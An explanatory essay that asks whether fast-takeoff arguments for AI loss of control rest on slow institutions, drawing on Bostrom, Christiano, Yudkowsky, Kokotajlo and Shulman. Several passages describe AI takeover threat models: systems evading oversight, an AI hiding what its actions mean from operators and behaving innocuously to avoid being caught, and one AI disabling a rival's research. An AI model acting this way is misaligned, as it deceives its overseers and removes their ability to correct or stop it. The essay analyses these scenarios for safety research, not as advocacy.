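# Do fast-takeoff arguments for loss of control depend on slow institutions?

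## Takeoff, loss of control and the pace of institutions

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Officials, engineers and voters could adjust to a century-long takeoff over generations, as they have to earlier technological change, but a week-long takeoff would end before most parliaments could schedule a debate. Some people who expect a short takeoff argue that humanity could lose control of AI because it would improve and act faster than governments, firms and economies can respond.

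The fast-takeoff argument for loss of control combines a claim about how fast AI systems gain ability with a claim about institutional speed. Institutional speed is how quickly governments, firms and other organisations notice a change, decide what to do about it and act.

The speed of government is usually measured by the regulatory cycle, the time officials take to identify a problem, draft a rule, negotiate it, adopt it, enforce it and revise it when its faults show. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contrasts the best AI systems, which improve noticeably from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. As an example of what can change in the meantime, it cites rules that single out risky AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also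 improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the worry beyond legislation to a whole series of challenges that would arrive far faster than existing institutions were designed to handle.

### Bostrom's three classes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known classes of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The research group AI Impacts restates them in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020): a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These periods run from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when one is radically superintelligent.

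Bostrom models the pace with a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, gives as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first human researchers supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimization power grows along with the system's intelligence. If the system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is even faster. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The guide expresses doubt about the argument. It describes the most controversial step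 as the assumption that a strong push before the crossover will either produce explosive growth by itself or bring the crossover close.

This ratio doesn't depend on how long a legislature takes to pass a law, though restrictive regulation might raise recalcitrance, a possibility the guide lists for whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). Bostrom brings in institutional speed when he describes what each class of takeoff would mean for the people living through it.

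According to the blog Productivity Readers' 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff would give humanity enough time to adapt and respond. People could try one policy after another, train new experts and organise political campaigns. A moderate takeoff would let them use existing institutions and tools to address the problem but leave little time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late, and they would have to rely on preparations they had already made.

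These descriptions assume that people and organisations work at about their present pace. A year or two is too short to build a new institution because that usually takes longer. Suppose a government could draft, test and enforce a sound law in a week. A two-year takeoff would then allow about a hundred rounds of trial and correction, the kind of opportunity Bostrom expects in a slow takeoff. The same government would gain much less in a takeoff of a few hours, since even a law made in a week would come too late. People's understanding of "slow" and "fast" therefore already depends on human reaction time, even though the definitions are stated only in clock time.

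Later usage is looser than Bostrom's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a "rapid takeoff" position, according to which AI that automates AI research compresses years of progress into months or weeks. That range includes both fast and moderate takeoffs on Bostrom's scale.

### Takeoff measured by world output

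In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a definition of slow takeoff based on economic growth. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

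World output is the combined gross domestic product (GDP) of all countries. GDP measures the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, so an AI system that sits unused in a laboratory adds little to GDP beyond the cost of building it.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) puts recent world growth at about 3 percent a year, which doubles output in a little over two decades. Doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100 percent. A more abrupt takeoff than Christiano's would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for any doubling in n years that came without an earlier doubling in 4n years or less, and found only very old candidates. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC,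 having never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. There was probably another case between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture, but the record for that period is sparser.

The two definitions can label the same events differently. For example, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model of AI progress predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay's author had earlier called this kind of scenario a "slow" takeoff. Under Bostrom's definition, the takeoff would start only near the end of those three years, and the final stretch of up to a year would make it moderate, or fast if it were short enough. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even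 faster takeoff, actually"* complains that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is further off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Christiano's definition describes a world in which the economy has already changed enormously before the fastest phase of growth begins, so governments would have had years of obvious warning. Unlike Bostrom's definition, it doesn't refer to what people would have time to do. Christiano expects that sequence, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expects economic growth of about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone.

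### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

One difficulty is that Bostrom and Christiano are timing different things, which Davidson separates. Capability takeoff is the rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone is using them. Impact takeoff is the rise in their effects on the economy and society. For economic impact, he measures from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to global GDP to when it has caused a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as by raising the rate of economic growth about tenfold. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other.

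AI's capabilities get ahead of its impact when systems improve quickly but regulations, safety concerns and other bottlenecks keep them out of the economy. If those obstacles give way only over several decades, a fast capability takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. Another Astral Codex Ten essay, *My AI Opinions*, calls this delay the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It puts a 25 percent chance on a gap of less than three years and a 50 percent chance on less than ten. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone who has thought hard about the question cannot say whether the delay would last one parliamentary term or several.

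Impact can also grow faster than capabilities. Sarma and colleagues describe a mild version, in which capabilities improve gradually but businesses adopt each modest improvement so quickly that the economy changes substantially. In Davidson's extreme version, regulations prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people intended, suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity. Capabilities might have climbed for years by then, but nearly all of the impact comes at once.

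Both of Davidson's examples depend on human institutions being slow to put AI to use, whereas the argument about lost control concerns how slowly people respond to a danger. Slow responses give an AI more time to do damage. Slow adoption may keep it away from money, infrastructure and authority for longer, which could help, but the public may also see few signs of what AI can do until very late. Making every institution faster would shorten both delays, so it would not obviously make people safer.

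### Loss of control and the point of no return

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Bengio and colleagues similarly define it as a situation in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions.

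Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must tend to use those capabilities harmfully. And people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. Speed is not one of the conditions, and Bengio and colleagues note that the scenarios in the literature differ in how quickly they unfold. Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of these scenarios is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

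In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for preventing loss of control is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome. It might come years before an AI holds political power, and years before world output doubles within a four-year period.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, developers have a superhuman AI that they still keep confined. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the risk. The AIs might then need years to conquer the world, but people would already have missed their chance to prevent it. In another example, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political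 opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence over the future gradually over several years, in which case the loss would have no exact date.

Faster institutions might help in the example of the confined AI, but not in that of the profitable AI systems. In the first example, people have too little time to act, so a government that could verify the danger and halt the rival projects within days might rescue the situation. In the second, people have time to act but do not want to, and even a legislature that could pass laws overnight would have no majority for the law needed.

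We can apply the same test to the wider family of arguments for loss of control. For each argument, we keep the AI systems' abilities and goals as described, suppose that governments and firms could notice, decide and act many times faster than they do today, and ask whether people would still lose control.

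## How the argument compares machine speed with human reaction time

Before we can run that test, we have to find the steps of the argument at which human slowness enters. A typical fast-takeoff argument for loss of control goes like this:

1. AI systems start to improve very quickly, because AI does much of the work of improving AI.
2. Only a few rounds of improvement separate the first danger sign that people could recognise from a system that could defeat their attempts to correct or stop it.
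3. People need more time to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out than those few rounds take.
4. Once such a system exists, it can plan and act faster than people can interrupt it.
5. No rival developer catches up soon enough to hold the leading system in check.
6. The leading system's goals conflict with what people intended, and it uses its advantage to pursue them.

Machine speed has two meanings here. In the argument that AI improves quickly, it means how soon a better system replaces the current one. In the argument that an AI can act before people interrupt it, it means how fast a single system thinks. Either kind of speed is possible without the other. An AI could think a thousand times as fast as a person without ever getting smarter, and a series of AIs could think at a human pace while each was twice as capable as the last.

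The claim that people react too late depends on how fast AI improves relative to how fast institutions respond. The claim about rivals depends on how fast AI improves relative to how fast knowledge spreads between developers. The claim about conflicting goals does not depend on speed.

### How fast a system thinks

Yudkowsky made the best-known case about thinking speed in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he compared the brain with physical limits. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, roughly one two-millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off more than a million times the minimum heat that thermodynamics requires for an irreversible computation. Yudkowsky concluded that a brain could in principle compute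 a million times as fast as ours without being smaller or colder. A human mind running at that speed would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and a thousand years' thinking in about eight and a half hours.

This claim is about what physics permits and leaves open how fast any actual AI would think. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says a computer built with current hardware could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. As a rough illustration, suppose a transistor switches a billion times a second and a neuron fires a hundred times a second. The transistor is then ten million times as fast, and dividing by the thousand operations per spike gives 10,000. The page presents this as a point about how quickly a machine could do the abstract work of thinking,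 and doesn't predict how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objects to such comparisons. The clock of a modern graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. But the chip can't do any useful computation in one tick. On the A100, a widely used AI chip, even accessing the L1 cache, a small store of fast memory, takes about 30 ticks. An AI's answer depends on a very long chain of such steps, so the ratio between the two frequencies is a poor guide to how long the answer takes.

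The objection is a good one, but the argument about interruption also works with a much smaller speed advantage. At 10,000 times human speed, a system has about a week of thinking time while an overseer takes one minute to read an alert. At 100 times human speed, it has about four days while an overseer takes an hour to reply. Either might be enough for a capable system to prepare its next move.

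A faster mind also does not necessarily think better. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who used "weak superintelligence" for a humanlike mind that runs much faster, and who doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. Fast thought cannot move anything by itself, but Yudkowsky answers that a fast mind would concentrate on obtaining fast tools, and he imagined one route that would take about a week.

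The slowness in this comparison is mostly biological. Members of a committee with no procedures would still need minutes to read a page. If government procedures became a hundred times faster, the speed of human thought would soon become the limit, and an AI that thought thousands of times faster would still have the advantage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. But oversight doesn't require a person to review every action. People could avoid having to match a system's speed by setting up automated checks in advance and limiting what the system may do. These safeguards can restrain it at machine speed, provided that it cannot defeat them.

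### How fast systems improve

Yudkowsky bases his case for rapid improvement on recursive self-improvement, the feedback that Bostrom expects once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Yudkowsky thinks people cannot do anything comparable by learning and practising, because their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago.

His analogy, in the same chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic, is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The physicists added layers of graphite and uranium slowly and steadily until k reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled about every two minutes, because about 1,200 generations of neutrons passed in that time and 1.0006 multiplied by itself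 1,200 times is about 2.

If each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one initial improvement produces an average of about 1,667 in total, or 1 / (1 − 0.9994), before the chain stops. If each improvement leads to 1.0006 more, the expected chain keeps growing for as long as the ratio holds. Researchers making slow, steady progress could therefore cross from the first case to the second without any sudden effort. Yudkowsky also warned against judging the speed of a finished AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists took years to build the reactor, but events inside it then happened at the speed of nuclear reactions.

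The reactor also shows how a slow component can hold back a fast process. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its neutrons came out late, by about ten seconds on average, but Fermi could control the reaction only because of this delay. Without it, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same neutron multiplication factor, k. In AI research, a similar delay might come from a long training run, scarce computing power or a person who has to approve the next step.

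Fast thinking doesn't automatically produce fast improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki note that saving effort at one stage of research need not shorten the whole cycle. If a cycle takes 100 days, 50 for thinking and 50 for running experiments on computers that are already fully occupied, an AI that thought a million times as fast as the researchers would cut it to just over 50 days. The speed of improvement would only about double. The AI could shorten the cycle further by choosing experiments that needed less computing power, but that takes good judgement as well as speed.

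Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about rapid progress without assuming a single AI that rewrites itself. In 2025 it estimated that worldwide research effort was growing by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does a small share of the work, but once its contribution rivals that of all human researchers, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate. Forethought expects this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

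Replying to Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gives three objections to the idea that a slightly less capable AI would already have transformed the world. Two are that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability, and that some tasks reward only complete success. The third is recursive improvement. Because the first two don't depend on the third, the sharp jump he expects could happen even if AI contributed little to AI research.

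### Reaction lag and adoption lag

The argument involves three kinds of human delay. Reaction lag is the time people need to notice a danger, decide what to do and carry it out. Adoption lag is the time an AI capability takes, once it exists, to become widely used in the economy. Copying lag is the time rivals need to match the leading AI developer.

The claim that people would respond too late depends on their reacting more slowly than technology changes. Forethought calls this problem "asymmetric acceleration". Technology can speed up while people still learn, talk and think at their old pace, and while many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If every process sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. But if ten times as much happened each year while people kept their old pace, it would be as though everyone were awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

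Forethought applies the same factor to the Cuban Missile Crisis. At ten times the speed, the crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. So a shorter deadline can lead to more dangerous decisions even when leaders meet it.

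Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also assumes slow politics. He considered strategies that need a majority of a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations, and thought they could sometimes work if their supporters had decades. Partly for this reason, he preferred trying to make sure the first powerful AI was friendly, which a small group could do.

Adoption lag has a less direct effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". An AI that designed one in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner. He expects such delays to continue until an AI becomes capable enough to get around the bureaucracy. If he is right, people might see so little of AI's progress in daily life that they recognise the danger late and have less time to respond.

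### Copying lag and the size of a lead

Several developers with AI systems of similar ability may be able to restrain one another. Copying lag matters because a leader that stays well ahead has no equal to restrain it. Yudkowsky describes a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever AI first passes some threshold. In one of his examples, an AI solves a key problem in biology three days before its rival and obtains molecular manufacturing six hours before the rival does. Six hours might be enough time for the leading AI to disable the rival's research.

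Kokotajlo argued that a modest lead could be decisive even in a more gradual takeoff. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he restates the argument and then corrects it. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) means technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

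He suggests that for much of history a 30-year lead in technology was not enough to dominate the world, but that it probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. He infers that the lead required becomes shorter as progress speeds up, falling to about three years at 10 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution and about four months at 100 times. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and he thought that an AI developer had a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years.

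A fixed lead in calendar time becomes a larger technical lead when capability doubles faster. If a developer is t months ahead and capability doubles every d months, its systems are 2^(t/d) times as capable as its rival's. With a six-month lead, they are twice as capable if the doubling time is six months and 64 times as capable if it is one month.

The lead would have to stay at six months, however, and Kokotajlo expected people to leak or steal secrets too slowly to help rivals much. During the Industrial Revolution, spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. A single company can hoard its ideas more easily, and during a soft takeoff it would need to do so for only a few years or even months. Espionage also doesn't always close a gap quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

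Kokotajlo later realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If public research produces 100 useful ideas a month and the leading developer has 300 secret ones, a rival that relies on public research needs three months to catch up. If public research speeds up tenfold, the rival catches up in about nine days, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

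He compares developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. The same happens when every developer keeps all of its ideas secret. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind blowing on both cars provided 90 percent of the acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

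The correction weakens the argument considerably. Kokotajlo now thinks that if a developer produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thinks a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. When a reader suggested that leaks and spying would speed up less than AI research, he agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

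Even Kokotajlo's measure of a decisive lead is uncertain. Another reader asked whether a leader's advantage should depend on how many ideas it has rather than on calendar time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was rough.

Faster copying would make it harder for one developer or AI to dominate the rest, but it would not clearly make people safer, because it would also give more people access to dangerous systems. A cautious leader would have less time to stop and fix its AI before a less careful rival caught up, which was part of the problem in Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI.

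### A timing condition

We can combine the speed of improvement with reaction lag in one inequality. The numbers that follow are illustrations, chosen to show how the quantities interact, and are not forecasts. People respond too late if

g × d < L

The warning window runs from the first sign of danger that people could recognise to the point of no return. Its length is g × d, where g is the number of times AI capability doubles during the window and d is the time each doubling takes. L is the reaction lag. The inequality treats capability as a single quantity that can double, although nobody has an agreed scale for it.

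Suppose g = 4 and d = 3 months, which gives a window of 12 months. A legislature that needs three years to pass and enforce a statute is too late, but a government that can issue and enforce an emergency order in three weeks has plenty of time. The results below show what happens if AI progress then becomes 10 or 20 times as fast while the government's pace stays the same.

| Speed of AI progress | Doubling time | Warning window | Three-week order | Three-year statute |
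|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | 3 months | 12 months | In time | Late |
| 10 times as fast | About 9 days | About 36 days | In time | Late |
| 20 times as fast | About 4.5 days | About 18 days | Late | Late |

The statute comes too late even at the starting speed, so its lateness doesn't depend on a faster takeoff. It would come in time only if each doubling took more than nine months. The order comes too late once progress is a little over 17 times the starting speed, because the window is then shorter than 21 days.

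How much the argument depends on slow institutions therefore varies with the doubling time, d. If d is three months, the argument holds for a government that can act only by statute but fails for one that can use an emergency order. At 20 times that speed, a government could still act in time if it cut its response time from three weeks to two. If each doubling took an hour, the window would last four hours, and almost any response that required people to meet and agree would come too late. At that speed, the argument requires only that people take several hours to agree on a response and carry it out, which would not ordinarily be considered slow.

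Suppose next that AI speeds up institutions as well, so that L shrinks in proportion to d. With AI progress and the legislature both 10 times as fast, the window lasts about 36 days and the statute takes about 110. The statute took three times as long as the window before, and it still does. In general, if both speed up by a factor s,

(L / s) / (g × d / s) = L / (g × d)

so the ratio doesn't change. A late institution stays late, and one that was in time stays in time. To catch up, the legislature would have to speed up three times as much as AI, which means passing and enforcing a three-year statute in about 36 days when AI progress is 10 times as fast.

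So far each case has had a constant doubling time. If AI improves AI, however, every doubling might take less time than the one before. Suppose that the first takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and so on:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. Bostrom's ratio produces this pattern if the system's effort doubles with its intelligence while recalcitrance halves. The rate of improvement then quadruples each time intelligence doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. No real system could double infinitely many times, and Sienicki and Sienicki list computing power, energy, data, hardware and diminishing returns among the limits that might stop the process much earlier. But the pattern could hold for a while, which would be enough to make a late start a serious disadvantage.

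A three-year statute begun on the first day would still be unfinished when the 24 months ended. Whether a three-week emergency order could be finished in time would depend on when people recognised the danger. About 23 days would remain after five doublings, just enough for the order, but only about 11 days after six. A government that judged its available time by the length of the last doubling would also be too optimistic, because all the remaining doublings together would take no longer than that one.

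The number of doublings in the window matters as much as their speed. If people recognise the danger two doublings later, g falls from 4 to 2, and the 12-month window shrinks to 6 months. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky describes a case where there may be almost no window. An AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators might exist only two hours before one that could hide everything. The less capable AI would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. If operators had no other sign of danger, g would be close to zero, and even a very fast government would respond too late. Tests that exposed such an AI earlier would help more than faster legislation.

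Missing the deadline doesn't by itself mean that people lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly propose comparing the time between important changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. They stress that safeguards don't necessarily fail when the response takes longer than the gap between changes. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can postpone deployment until new safeguards are ready. Frequent small changes may also be easier to handle than one large one.

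The same qualification applies to g × d < L. In the example, if a rule already required developers to halt at the first danger sign, legislators would not need to pass a new statute within 12 months. The reaction lag, L, would be the time needed to detect the sign and enforce the halt. Preparation can therefore shorten L without making any institution work faster.

### Evidence on the speed of AI research

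Whether d is shrinking is partly an empirical question. In a 2023 talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, Davidson recommended that AI companies look for early signs that AI was speeding up AI progress. They could track whether software was improving faster, test whether AI systems could complete difficult research tasks on their own, and measure how much more productive AI made their employees.

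Forethought estimated that the physical computation used for notable training runs was growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year. It also estimated that better algorithms made training about 3 times as efficient each year, and that improvements made after the main training run added roughly another factor of 3. Together these are equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year, or doubling it about every two and a half months. This is close to the three months in the example, but the two numbers measure different things. Doubling the effective computation behind a model does not necessarily double its ability to do research, let alone its ability to escape human control.

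AI already does some of the work of AI research. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two examples. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, generated ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and drafted papers in research environments that people supplied. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, combined a language model's proposals with search and automatic evaluation to improve algorithms and computing procedures, including infrastructure important for building AI.

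Both systems show that AI can contribute to research, but not that d is getting shorter. To find that out, someone would have to time the whole development cycle over several generations of models and check whether each generation contributes more to the research than the one before.

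## Whether danger could arrive before large economic effects

The early doubling of world output that Christiano expects would give governments years of notice, because a sudden change in the economy would be hard to miss. But if output grew at its usual rate until an AI took control, a government waiting for economic upheaval would act too late.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these two possibilities in an online chat in September 2021. They disagreed about both how AI's abilities would grow and adoption lag. Their disagreement about the lag explains much of why only Christiano expected an economic warning.

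### Yudkowsky's argument from slow approvals

Yudkowsky thinks most of the economy resembles his vaccine example, in which approval takes far longer than design. He says that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that the law largely forbids building houses. Rich countries could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more housing, yet they don't. He expects similar restrictions to limit AI's economic effects. For instance, flawless machine translation would remove the language barrier to foreign trade and hiring but not the legal barriers.

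His argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano has roughly four steps:

1. Most large gains in output need somebody's permission.
2. An AI that is merely clever can't get that permission much faster than people can, so it adds little to output.
3. An AI that could quickly get around the approvals, against the resistance of officials in many countries, would be capable enough to take control.
4. Output therefore stays close to its trend until an AI can take control.

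The argument depends mostly on its third step. Yudkowsky thinks slow institutions leave little gap between the point when AI can transform the economy and the point when it can overpower humanity, because they raise the level of ability an AI needs before it can transform anything. People usually assume that the first point comes some time before the second. Yudkowsky compares e-gold, an early digital currency, with Bitcoin. A version of e-gold that was 10 percent better would have been just as illegal as the original. To succeed, somebody had to invent a currency that could defy regulators for long enough to grow.

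He allows for exceptions. Nobody needs a licence to sell a coding assistant or a romantic chatbot, so he would look there first for a sudden jump in income. He also said his view didn't rule out 10 percent growth in a year, but he would take it as a sign that Christiano was right if AI clearly caused it.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks regulation blocks too little of the economy to delay large economic effects until after AI becomes dangerous. Asked where an AI boom could take place, he listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. He accepted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build these things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

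He expects AI's usefulness to grow gradually in each of these industries and in AI research. He expects AI to eventually double the productivity of the whole research field. Productivity might double again six months later, and again three months after that. Investors would see this coming. In 2021 he estimated that spending was about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion a year on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach something like trillions of dollars before a takeoff.

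He argues that with that much money at stake, somebody will already have taken every profitable smaller step. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that only transformed the economy, and collected the profits in the meantime. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, so the slower process would have happened first.

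Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from areas with few investors. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on developing vehicles of all kinds. Companies could likewise put a trillion dollars into AI research while the dangerous system came from a small project elsewhere. He also thought Christiano was imagining an unusually sensible world. If investors always recognised and acted on the best opportunities, he said, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready on the first day of the Covid-19 pandemic.

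Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, became the main limit on research. Christiano conceded that AI would then never double the field's productivity and his forecast would be wrong. He added that a hard (abrupt) takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. Unused abilities would pile up in the meantime and take effect together.

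Slow adoption can therefore make a takeoff more abrupt and harder to see coming. Both forecasts also depend on how fast institutions move. Yudkowsky expects little economic warning partly because approvals are slow, while Christiano expects ample warning because he assumes people will put AI to work reasonably soon after it becomes useful.

### How much of the economy needs permission

In a follow-up conversation with Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that regulation doesn't stop every large increase in output, and went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allows robotic factories. The main limit is which tasks robots can do cheaply enough, and a company can build its next factory wherever the government is friendly. Software development is worth close to half a trillion dollars, and its internal workings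 are almost entirely unregulated. Warehouses, sales and marketing also face few restrictions. Even in law and medicine, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and so serve many more people. Pharmaceuticals, the source of Yudkowsky's favourite example, are in the most regulated tenth of the economy.

Yudkowsky objected that this kind of reasoning would have produced a false prediction in early 2020. With so many governments in the world, it would have seemed likely that some would let companies quickly build mRNA vaccine factories, well before American approval, and sell the doses to anyone willing to pay a high price. He also pointed to things companies could do with existing technology but don't, such as filling a new, fenced-off city with robotic cars.

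Shulman replied that past growth figures already include a normal amount of error and folly. He expected AI to lose a typical share of its potential to such failures and still have an enormous effect. His own predictions about the pandemic response were mixed. He lost a bet at even odds that the United States would control the pandemic, but correctly bet that vaccines would be approved and deployed faster than ever before.

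Shulman has the stronger argument about how much of the economy needs permission, since vaccines are a poor guide to how freely warehouses can adopt new technology. But even when a company is legally free to adopt a technology, it can take years to do so, and customers may not want much more of the product. Yudkowsky noted that Amazon would not ship ten times as many goods if its warehouse costs fell to a tenth, though Shulman thought Amazon still had a lot of market share to gain.

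Shulman expects AI at a broadly human level to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, so most of the economic warning would have to come from weaker systems. He thinks it will, because even weaker systems would have advantages such as a huge amount of experience.

### What faster institutions would change

If regulators could assess a new use of AI in a day and firms could adopt it within a week, the first two steps of Yudkowsky's argument would fail. AI too weak to take control could add to output almost as soon as it existed, but whether anyone saw the effect would depend on how long AI stayed at that level. Governments would see nearly five years of unusual growth if it stayed there for five years, but no statistical office would notice the effect if it stayed there for only two weeks, however quickly everyone had adopted it.

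Yudkowsky expects this period to be short for reasons unrelated to institutions. Late in the exchange, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky expected no sudden fortunes from AI because of regulatory bottlenecks and "general sluggishness". Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the dangerous system would also be the first to cross some capability threshold. It might be the first with the core of general intelligence, or the first whose improvements sustain themselves, like the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

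Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* divides Yudkowsky's objections similarly. It calls regulation and the possibility that AI systems will hide their abilities "contingent" disagreements, and treats the thresholds as fundamental.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar in design, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward doing so. He infers that a small design change can produce a large, sudden gain in general ability. Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at both. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they would probably find such a change early.

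Astral Codex Ten found Christiano's reply persuasive enough to put little weight on the comparison between AI and evolution. The essay also works out what the comparison would imply if taken literally. Humans split from their common ancestor with chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. That would be too short for a four-year doubling of world output, even with no adoption lag. The essay calls the calculation forced, and nothing suggests that AI and evolution follow the same schedule.

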